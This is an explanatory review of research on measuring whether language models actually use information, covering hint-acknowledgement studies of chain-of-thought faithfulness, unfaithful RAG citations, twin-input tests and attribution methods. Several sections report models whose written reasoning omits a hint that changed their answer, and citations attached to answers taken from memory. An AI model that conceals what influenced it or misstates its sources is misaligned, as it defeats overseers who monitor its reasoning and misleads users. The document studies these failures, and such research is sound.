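$$P_o = \frac{1095+54}{2034} = 0.565, \qquad P_e = 0.972 \times 0.539 + 0.028 \times 0.461 = 0.537$$

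$$\kappa = \frac{0.565-0.537}{1-0.537} \approx 0.06$$

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from Sonnet applying a stricter standard than the pipeline. Sonnet accepted almost nothing that the pipeline rejected. Given how often each classifier labelled cases as yes, the highest kappa they could have reached is about 0.064, so a kappa this low doesn't mean that they labelled almost at random.

The grader hint shows the reverse. The classifiers disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 cases, although their overall rates are only 2.9 points apart. The pipeline alone accepted 313 of these cases and Sonnet alone accepted 230, so the disagreements, whether errors or differences of reading, largely cancel in the totals. With rates this close, kappa could have reached about 0.91, but it was 0.42, and a difference in strictness can't explain much of that gap.

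The choice of classifier also changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to show how stable the order is. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across both classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's fall of six places. The sycophancy hint probably accounts for much of that fall, because Sonnet classified Qwen as acknowledging 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the sycophancy hints that did.

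Chua and Evans found a milder effect when they changed their LLM judge's prompt in early experiments. The acknowledgement rates changed, but similarly for all the models. This is compatible with Young's finding, because Young compared an LLM judge with a method that relies mainly on keywords, whereas Chua and Evans varied the instructions to an LLM judge.

Published rates for a single model can differ even more, because studies also use different hints. These are four results for DeepSeek-R1:

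| Study | Hints | What counted as acknowledgement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | The reasoning acknowledges the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | The reasoning describes the hint's effect on the answer | 59% |
| Young, Sonnet | Five kinds | The hint serves as a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
| Young, pipeline | The same five | A keyword matches, or most of three LLM judges accept the case | 94.8% |

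The first row is from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen, Benton and colleagues, whose hint categories Young adopted. Young describes the 39% as the rate for sycophancy hints in the introduction to the classifier comparison, but as the rate across six kinds of hint in *Lie to Me*. The second description is probably right, since the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet given with it is also an overall rate. Young suggests that the rate in the replication was higher because its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and Sonnet applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. Nobody has separated these causes.

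### "The professor suggested B"

Young concludes that the classifiers disagree because the keyword search measures whether a model mentions the hint, while Sonnet measures whether the model depends on it. When a model mentions the professor's suggestion and then works through the chemistry to B, the keyword search counts an acknowledgement. Sonnet doesn't, because the analysis makes the professor's opinion look incidental. Young considers both readings defensible.

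The keyword search is plainly correct about whether the model mentioned the hint. Sonnet's reading is harder to defend as a claim about whether the model relied on the hint, because in every one of these cases the model had given a different answer without it. If chemistry alone had led the model to B, it should normally have answered B without the hint too.

"No" may still be the right label for acknowledgement, but for a different reason. The text presents B as the result of an independent analysis when the answer had moved with the professor's opinion. Two judges could both tick "no" for opposite reasons, one because the hint seems to have had no effect and the other because it had an effect that the model did not admit.

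Young's judges may not have had the information they needed to avoid this. *Lie to Me* describes their prompt as containing the kind of hint, its target answer and the model's reasoning, but doesn't mention the model's answer without the hint. The prompt asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it to reach the answer. The judges therefore had to infer from the text whether the model had relied on the hint, which the experiment had already tested. METR instead told its judges that the model had used the hint, and asked only whether the reasoning reflected this.

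In some cases, the hint may not have influenced the answer. With the consistency hint, the answer changed to the hinted one in only 650 of about 5,980 runs. If 1% of runs would have changed that way by chance, then in about 60 of those 650 cases the model had no influence to acknowledge. Sixty such cases would make little difference among the 3,232 for the unethical hint. Chance changes could explain part of the low acknowledgement rate for consistency hints, although the 1% is only an illustration and Young did not repeat the runs to measure the actual rate.

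Sonnet is sometimes the more lenient judge. With metadata hints, only Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 297 cases, and only the pipeline did in 151. In Young's example, the model writes that answer D seems most consistent with "the expected format". The phrase matches no keyword, but Sonnet reads it as an indirect reference to the answer key in the tags. Sonnet may be right, or the model may have meant the format of the question. A written rule could settle whether such phrases count, but judges still wouldn't know what the model was referring to.

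How often a judge finds the hint mentioned also depends on whether the judge reads the model's reasoning or only its final answer. With a simple keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. There may be a more mundane explanation, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and an answer that does only that has little room for reasons.

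Young's comparison can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the judge. Sonnet and the pipeline's three LLM judges were given the same load-bearing prompt, so the rule differed only between the LLMs and the keyword search. If the published rate is right, the keyword search had already accepted 96.8% of sycophancy-hint cases, so the three judges received very few of them. They might have rejected most of the 883 disputed cases, as Sonnet did. Having them label those cases would be an easy way to check.

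METR's analysis comes closer to isolating the effect of the judging rule, because it used the same model, OpenAI's o3, to judge under two rules. The strict rule required the reasoning to acknowledge the hint. The relaxed rule also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of working out the hint, even if it didn't say where those steps came from. In METR's illustration, the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning fails the strict rule but passes the relaxed one.

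Changing the definition was enough to make a worrying result reassuring, even though the judge model stayed the same. Models did not reliably acknowledge even complicated hints under the strict rule, but more than 97% of cases passed under the relaxed rule once the hints were too hard for the model to decode confidently without writing anything down.

### What human readers add

Young had no human labels and lists this as a limitation. Other researchers have checked judges against people, though on small samples or on a different question.

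Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, labelled 100 hint cases by hand and compared their labels with those of their LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b. The judge's prompt covered a case close to the professor example. A model that called the professor's suggestion important supporting evidence counted as acknowledging the hint, but a model that wrote that it would have picked B anyway did not.

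The judge matched the human labels 80% of the time, but a judge that always answered "no" would have matched them 84% of the time. Only 36% of the acknowledgements the judge reported were ones the humans had also found, and it found only 31% of those the humans found. These percentages imply that the humans found 16 acknowledgements and the judge 14, with 5 in common. Kappa is about 0.22. The judge's overall rate was close to the human one, so it was much better at estimating how often models acknowledge a hint than at identifying the replies in which they do.

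Zaman and Srivastava were mainly interested in cases where the model didn't acknowledge the hint, so they repeated two of their analyses using only reasoning that didn't contain the hint's words. The trends hardly changed. Repeating an analysis with a stricter, observable label in place of the interpretive one is a sensible way to check that the result doesn't depend on a poor judge.

METR labelled 105 samples by hand. The strict judge missed about 10% of the cases that the human considered unacknowledged, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. These error rates may be slightly too low because METR refined the judge after looking at the samples. The relaxed judge matched the human on all 105, but only four of those failed the relaxed rule, so, as in the dinner batch, the agreement was weak evidence that the judge could identify failures reliably. When METR later reviewed the cases that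 this judge had flagged among the harder hints, it found that 80% of the flags were wrong.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of human labels here, but it doesn't use hints. Two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models and decided whether each reflected how the model had reached its answer. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, or a justification that seemed to have been written after the answer was fixed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the subject.

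That figure describes the labels that remained after the experts worked alone, discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded whatever they could not resolve. Two experts can therefore reach a consensus on most cases, but the figure doesn't measure how well two people would agree if each read the reasoning independently. An evaluator needs to know that before relying on a single annotator.

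The experts' consensus also doesn't establish that their labels are correct. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and use the visible signs as a practical substitute. They use the experts' labels to score other methods, including some that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. LLM judges generally scored best, but they have an advantage because they judge by reading text, as the experts did. If altering a step changes the answer but the experts thought the reasoning didn't affect it, the experts may be wrong.

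People find narrower questions easier. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), three annotators read each example and judged whether the model's final answer was consistent with its own reasoning. They agreed strongly with one another, and the LLM judge agreed strongly with their majority label. The paper also calls this "faithfulness", but the annotators only had to compare two pieces of text. If a model's reasoning concludes B and its answer is C, a reader can see the mismatch without having to explain why it happened.

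### What a missing acknowledgement means

Even when researchers agree that a hint changed the answer and that the reasoning doesn't acknowledge it, they disagree about what this implies. Chen and colleagues found low rates of acknowledgement, which raised doubts about whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects more broadly to treating such reasoning as an explanation of the model's behaviour, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought treat it this way.

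Zaman and Srivastava answer that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account of it in a few paragraphs has to leave things out. On this view, the hint test measures whether the model reports a known influence, and failing to report it doesn't prove that the stated reasoning was false.

Their best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between inputs. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after reading the input $x$ and the reasoning $c$. The plain question is $x$, the question with the hint is $x_h$, and the model's reasoning on each is $c$ and $c_h$. Zaman and Srivastava calculated two averages over many questions:

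$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

To measure the indirect effect, they took reasoning that the model had written with the hint present but that did not acknowledge it, and attached it to the question without the hint. With the professor hint, this made the hinted answer more likely for all three models and all three sets of questions. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and wasn't merely a justification added afterwards. But the direct effect was often of similar size, so part of the hint's influence bypassed the written reasoning.

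This is good evidence against calling all such reasoning decorative. But it is little help to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what influenced the model. Even if the argument for B persuaded the model, the reader has no way of learning that the model would have argued for A without the mention of the professor.

A second experiment by Zaman and Srivastava supports their case less well than they suggest. They generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that had moved to the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$. They take the rise as a sign that many omissions are due to limited space. But each response had the same budget as before, and the chance of at least one acknowledgement must rise with more attempts unless the chance on each is zero.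 In ordinary single runs, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in 17% to 20% of cases. If the chance on each attempt is 17%, at least one of 16 independent attempts would acknowledge the hint about 95% of the time. The result shows that the model sometimes acknowledges the hint, but not that it would do so more often if it could write more. Extra attempts made little difference for the metadata hint or for one that marked the answer with black squares.

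METR asks whether a reader can detect that a model used a hint, rather than whether the model admits it. It gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, with hints ranging from the plain answer to small puzzles. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Among 21,272 cases where the model needed written reasoning to decode the hint, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint.

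METR then gave o3 the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the hint, and asked whether the model had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases with a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. A judge can tell that a model used a hint when it claims divine inspiration and then computes something unrelated to the problem, whether or not it admits using the hint.

These conditions favoured the detector. METR had to instruct the models forcefully to use the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. These instructions made some of the reasoning odd. The cases without hints also came from easier problems, which the models could solve unaided, so the two groups differed in more than the hint. METR presents the detector as a proof of concept.

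The result also doesn't carry over easily to simple information. METR expects that a model may give a flattering answer, or let someone's ethnicity affect its view of a CV, without leaving any sign in its reasoning. Neither requires the model to work anything out in writing. Using a note that the user is vegetarian doesn't either, so an assistant could choose between soup and stew based on the note while writing only about the cold weather.

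## Can a reader tell from one output whether the information was used?

A reader usually can't tell from one output whether the model used the information, and more careful reading doesn't help. In the Berlin example from Wallat and colleagues, a reader can spot a bad citation if the cited document only praises the city's nightlife. But if the document does name Berlin as the capital, the output doesn't show whether the model needed the document to answer.

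A reader can therefore check only whether the document supports the statement, but their definition of a faithful citation also requires the document to have affected the statement.

Two predictions follow from this definition, and researchers have tested both experimentally. If the model relied on the cited document, changing the relevant fact in that document should change the statement or make the model fall back on other evidence, and adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation.

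### Planting words in another passage

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested the prediction about irrelevant text on Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a document that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. If the model then cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign of "post-rationalisation", in which the model settles on an answer before looking for a document that matches it.

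The model cited the doctored document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but left it uncited. The last result is the source of the paper's figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations. That figure describes one older model on inputs designed to mislead it, and the experiment had no comparison run without the planted phrase.

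Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison and used a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
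3. The model answers again. The researchers find the sentence closest to the original one and check whether it now cites the doctored passage.
4. They work out how often the model cites that passage without the planted words, and subtract:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

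The table gives results for two sets of questions, NQ (answered from Wikipedia) and RAGTruth (answered from other web text).

| Doctored passage | What counts | Questions | Planted | Not planted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited | Citation for the same claim | NQ | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Uncited | Citation for the same claim | RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | +2.9 |
| Cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | NQ | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
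| Cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

For uncited passages, the citation rate without the four planted words is zero by design. The researchers picked these passages because the model did not cite them when given the original input. Removing the four words restored that input, and the model gave the same answer because it always chose the most likely next word.

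The raw rates in the lower rows are misleading as evidence of post-rationalisation, because the researchers had selected passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. Across four sets of questions, the model cited the doctored passage 79% to 90% of the time, but without planting the rate was 100%. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim whose text they had copied, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the specific phrase, so their 55% does not necessarily contain this error.

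Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which claims more than the experiment shows. In the untouched run, the model cited the passage about Ledger, which supports the answer and may well have produced it. They measured how often four planted words can move a citation away from the original passage. They also concede that the model may simply have been following its instructions to answer only from the passages, since the doctored passage did contain the claim's words.

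A model's citation can also change while its answer still comes from the original source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal workings of one model and, according to a later summary, found that it chose citations by shallow rules, in a process running alongside the one that produced the answer. If other models work this way, the planting probe mostly tests how they attach citations. Finding out where an answer came from requires changing the fact itself.

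### Changing the fact in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly years. They chose a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original.

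One such edit changed the first iPhone's date in the passages to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. Another changed the year given for *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of the edited passages.

Across six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their answers from the passages, so a reader could not tell from the presence of a citation which kind of answer it was.

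Three annotators also tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Each read the same 120 items, which included the question, the edited passages and the answer. Their labels matched the automatic ones 77% to 82% of the time (kappa 0.54 to 0.64), and agreement between pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.49 to 0.60. This was easier than judging an ordinary citation, because the edits made the passages contradict the model's memory.

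The annotators' majority label differed from the automatic label on 20 items. In 18 of these, the model had followed the passages, but the annotators judged that it had answered from memory. In 15 of the 18, the model had also objected to what the passages stated. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people read a plainly false answer as the model's own error, even when the model copied it accurately.

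Programs that check whether a passage supports a claim could not pick out the answers from memory at all. After the edit, none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 answers from memory contained the value it gave, so a simple search for the year would have found the contradiction. When the model answered from the passages, the cited passage contained the value 96.5% of the time. Abbas and colleagues attribute the programs' failure to the nature of support, since a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That explains the Berlin case well, but it can't explain this result, because the cited passages contradicted the answers.

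### Twin inputs and net use

Replacing a well-known date makes the passages contradict what the model learned in training. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by tracing an arbitrary fact that could not have been in the training data. Zhang (2026) used this method in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* with models that speak as characters in a game.

In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model's input contains both the Spanish sentence and the list of languages the character speaks. Zhang tested whether models give the appropriate reply, which leaves out the mirror.

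Each of 480 scenes has two versions, called twin inputs, that differ only in the hidden fact, an object and a place. A program searches each reply for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms. The reply scores a "target" if it names the object or the place from its own version, and a "foil" if it names either one from the twin. If a reply names two different objects, the program counts neither, and the same rule applies to places. Net use is the share of replies with a target minus the share with a foil, averaged over both versions.

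Subtracting the foils removes guesses. Suppose the hidden fact is "the glove is in the church" in version A and "the broom is in the stairwell" in version B. A model writes 100 replies to each version. For each version, 60 replies repeat the hidden fact, 30 are guesses of "the church" regardless of the input, and 10 state that the character heard nothing.

| | Version A (glove, church) | Version B (broom, stairwell) |
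|---|---|---|
| Replies that name their own version's fact | 60 + 30 = 90 | 60 |
| Replies that name the twin's fact | 0 | 30 |
| Difference | 90 | 30 |

On average, 75% of the replies name their own version's fact, but net use is (90 + 30) / 2 = 60 percentage points. The guess "the church" counts as a target in version A and as a foil in version B, so it cancels out.

The same calculation shows why net use measures dependence. Let $P(a \mid A)$ be the chance that a reply to version A names fact $a$, and so on. Then

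$$\text{net use} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(a \mid A) - P(b \mid A) + P(b \mid B) - P(a \mid B)\big]$$

$$= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\big(P(a \mid A) - P(a \mid B)\big) + \big(P(b \mid B) - P(b \mid A)\big)\big]$$

The second line is how much more likely the reply is to name a fact when the input contains that fact instead of the twin's, averaged over the two facts. In the example, the increase is 0.9 − 0.3 for the church fact and 0.6 − 0 for the stairwell fact, so the average is again 60 points.

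Zhang ran 11 open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters on the scenes about speech. Net use was 66.7 points when the character did not know the language, and 72.2 points when the speech was in English but marked as inaudible to the character. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, 0.3% of replies named the target, so models rarely named it by chance.

Six proprietary models and the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only the direct question about what was said, which also drew more leaks from the 11 smaller models than other questions did:

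| Net use, direct question (points) | Unknown language | Inaudible speech |
|---|---|---|
| 11 smaller open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |

When the character could understand the speech, the proprietary models repeated its content in at least 99% of replies, so a general tendency to leave out information doesn't explain the low rates.

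Asking a model whether the character understood the speech is a poor substitute for this test. Ten of the 11 smaller models answered that question correctly in 87% to 100% of scenes, but net use was still 68.4 points in the scenes where the models answered correctly.

The rates also depend on how the scene is written, so a net-use figure describes a model with a particular input format. In another set of scenes with unheard speech, changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B's rate from zero to more than 60 points. Changing four features of the prompt at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from zero to 21.4.

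Twin inputs can show that a model's decisions, as well as what it mentions, depend on a piece of information. Zhang had four of the open-weight models choose which of two places the character should search. The character could not have known the hidden fact, but switching it from one place to the other changed how often the models chose a given place by 49 to 63 percentage points.

### How good is the program that reads the replies?

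Net use relies on the program to recognise objects and places, so Zhang had people check the program's labels. The annotators saw each reply with the two candidate facts and marked whether the reply used either fact. They did not know the model, the condition or the program's label.

An annotator who was not an author labelled 150 replies and matched the program on 146, for a kappa of 0.95. The four mismatches were borderline references, such as "the lot" for a parking lot. An author labelled another 640 replies. Eight remained unresolved, and the author matched the program on 627 of the other 632, for a kappa of 0.98. Using the human labels would have changed net use by at most 2.8 points in any condition.

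These kappas measure agreement between a person and a fixed rule. Since each sample had only one annotator, they don't show how well two people would agree. In the sample of 150, neither the annotator nor the program found any foils, so that sample can't show whether the program recognises foils.

The annotators' question contained the word "use", but they checked whether an object or place appeared in the reply, which is mention. Mention is observable, so their near-perfect agreement with the program is to be expected. The evidence for dependence comes from comparing the twins, and the annotators could not have found it by reading more closely.

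### What an average leaves out

Zhang acknowledges that net use doesn't show which individual replies used the hidden fact. In the worked example, suppose all 90 replies that name the target in version A just say "Try the church". An evaluator can estimate that 60 of them depended on the hidden fact and 30 were guesses, but can't say with confidence which kind any one reply is.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. A model keeping a secret may avoid naming the church in version A, where the church is the secret, but guess it freely in version B. This avoidance lowers net use even though it depends on the hidden fact. If other replies leak the fact, net use could be close to zero.

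A single reply can still be strong evidence when the fact is hard to guess. Gemma-4-31B, playing a character who could not hear the speech, answered "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer". Even someone who knew the lists of 12 objects and 12 places would have only a 1 in 144 chance of guessing both correctly. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a document that differ only in an invented name, date or other value. If a model repeats an invented name, it almost certainly got it from the document.

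In such cases, a reader can infer that the model used the information if the output mentions it, because whoever prepared the input has ruled out other sources. If the output doesn't mention the information, the model may still have used it, for example to choose where to search or what to cook.

### When two sources supply the same fact

Suppose the assistant's memory contains the note "The user is vegetarian", and the user also wrote "I don't eat meat" earlier in the conversation. If an evaluator deletes the note, the recommendations may stay the same. In that case they don't depend on the note being present, but they may still depend entirely on the user's diet, which the model can read in the earlier message.

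This affects methods that work by deletion. One widely used method, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), removes random sets of sentences from the input and records how likely the model is to produce its original response each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts this likelihood from which sentences remain, and each sentence's weight is its score. This can be very effective when one sentence alone caused the response. When a document contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

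Use is harder to judge when a document repeats a fact, as when a report shows a figure in a chart and again in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly about long documents, covered the passage that the benchmark lists as the source, and asked again. Then they covered every copy they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was covered but not when all the copies were. There were only 25 to 32 such questions per model, but the effect was large for every model.

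Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a deletion test can confuse:

- Did the model need this particular passage? Covering the passage tests this.
- Did the answer depend on the fact? Covering every copy tests this.
- Which copy did the model read? Neither test can show this, because the answer survives as long as either copy remains.

When the input contained copies of a passage, ContextCite gave the listed passage only about a third of the score it gave to passages without copies, and divided the rest among the other copies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that deletion can also give duplicates too much total credit. A low score may therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the input contains another copy of it.

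The second source may also be the model's training, which an evaluator can't hide. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained three models on additional texts and then scored passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite. Which passages ranked highest often changed after the training. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That seems right if the score is meant to show support, but a score meant to show dependence should fall once the model no longer needs the passage.

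They also adapted the methods to label whether each passage contributed through the input or through the model's memory. The labels were right about half the time, which is chance level. But the "correct" label recorded only whether the passage came from the training texts. A model can know a fact from training and still take it from the input, so the "correct" label doesn't show which source the model used.

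Changing a fact in a document can show that a model uses the document, even when deleting the document doesn't change the answer. If an evaluator deletes the Berlin document, the model still answers "Berlin". If the evaluator changes the document to "The capital of Germany is Bonn", the model may answer "Bonn". In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet its answers matched the edited passages in 191 of those cases. A model's ability to produce a fact without the document is therefore weak evidence that it didn't use the document when it was provided.

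On the same claims, ContextCite was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from a passage. Abbas and colleagues defined the correct labels by replacement, so this result shows that deletion and replacement disagree, but not necessarily that deletion is wrong. Anyone who reports dependence should say whether they removed the information or changed it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a benchmark called ECHOQA, in which some passages are not enough to answer the question unless the model combines them with what it already knows. Such an answer depends on both the passage and the model's memory, so it can't be attributed to only one of them.

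### When the edit changes the behaviour

A comparison between inputs can mislead if the edit does more than change the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced values in the text of passages but not in their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029, and a model that took 2016 from the title would count as answering from memory. They found the problem when human labels disagreed with the automatic ones in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. After they changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the value, the measured rate of answering from memory for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

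The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, and the model might have relied on the passage if the date had been plausible. Abbas and colleagues concede that their test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence.

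Editing the passages can also produce replies that would rarely occur otherwise. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false year 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. It questioned the passages in this way in about a quarter of all cases. Abbas and colleagues count these replies as following the passages, which gives the model a 13.3% rate of answering from memory. Excluding these replies would raise that rate to 20.0%.

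The way the false fact is written also affects how likely a model is to repeat it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the same claim. The passage made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, raising its probability by a median of 0.19. *MemoReason* (2026) warns that when researchers have a model rewrite a whole passage around a false fact, the rewrite may also move the evidence or change the reasoning required.

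Zhang's twins avoid most of these problems, because a glove in a church is no stranger than a broom in a stairwell and neither contradicts anything the model has learned. But they do this by using only facts the model could not already have known. So although they can show that a character leaked a secret, they can't show whether a model that already knew the capital of Germany took "Berlin" from the document it cited.

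## How do the wording, the rating scale and the screen change the labels?

Even labels for support, which only require an annotator to compare two texts, depend on how a team sets up the task. The same person may label the same reply differently if they see someone else's label first, have five answer options instead of two, or see only part of the document on the screen.

### Labels that annotators see before they decide

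Reading passages is slow, so some teams use an LLM judge to label everything first and then ask people to accept or correct its labels. This is called post-editing. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the final label is the annotator's own judgement.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, collected support labels both ways. TREC is a series of evaluations of search systems, for which the US standards agency NIST provides annotators. Forty-five entries in 2024 answered questions from web search logs and cited passages for their sentences. An annotator read each sentence next to the first passage it cited and chose full support, partial support or no support. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs.

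On 22 topics, the annotators labelled without seeing GPT-4o's label, and 56% of their 6,742 labels matched it exactly. On 14 other topics, they could see GPT-4o's label before choosing, and 72% of their 4,165 labels matched it. The kappas calculated from the published counts are about 0.33 without GPT-4o's label visible and 0.57 with it.

The gap of 16 points is not a clean estimate of the effect of showing the label, because the topics differed. If the second set happened to have clearer passages, agreement would have been higher there anyway. The published totals allow a partial check, since they show how often annotators agreed with each of GPT-4o's labels:

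| GPT-4o's label | Annotators agreed, from scratch | Annotators agreed, label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

GPT-4o gave slightly fewer "partial" labels on the second set of topics, but this explains very little of the difference in agreement. If each label had kept its agreement rate from the first set, the second set's mix of labels would have produced about 57% agreement. The totals can't rule out that the second set's passages were easier to judge.

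Annotators still rejected some of the labels they were shown. The strongest disagreement, where GPT-4o chose full support and the annotator chose none, occurred in 5.9% of pairs labelled from scratch and 6.3% of pairs labelled with GPT-4o's label shown. Agreement rose most on "partial support", where one would expect anchoring to have the most effect, because annotators have less reason to overrule a debatable label than a plainly wrong one.

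Agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show who was right, so Thakur and colleagues rechecked 537 of the disagreements, sampling about 15 per topic. An independent person and a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled them from scratch. Their kappas with the two original labellers were:

| | With the original annotator | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person, from-scratch topics | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| Independent person, post-edited topics | 0.07 | 0.27 |
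| Llama, from-scratch topics | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Llama, post-edited topics | −0.06 | 0.46 |

These kappas are very low, but the selection of items made low values almost inevitable. The original annotator and GPT-4o had chosen different labels for every pair in the sample, so a third reader could not match both. On the from-scratch topics, the independent person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time, matched the annotator 31% of the time, and chose the remaining label in the other 18%. The sample also left out all the easy pairs on which everyone would have agreed. If the independent person had labelled every pair, and had chosen the shared label wherever the annotator and GPT-4o agreed, they would have matched the annotators about 70% of the time and GPT-4o about 78%.

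The recheck is evidence that the original annotators made mistakes. One found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave those ages. The recheck is weaker evidence for Thakur and colleagues' view that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. One independent person's labels give little basis for trusting GPT-4o, and Llama's agreement adds little because it had the same prompt and may have the same biases. On the contested pairs, the original annotators chose "no support" 47% of the time, both models chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent person chose "full support" half the time. These differences may only mean that the annotators, the models and the independent person used different thresholds for each label.

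The annotators and GPT-4o ranked the 45 entries in similar orders, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. The labels may therefore be good enough for comparing systems, but not for deciding which sentences to trust.

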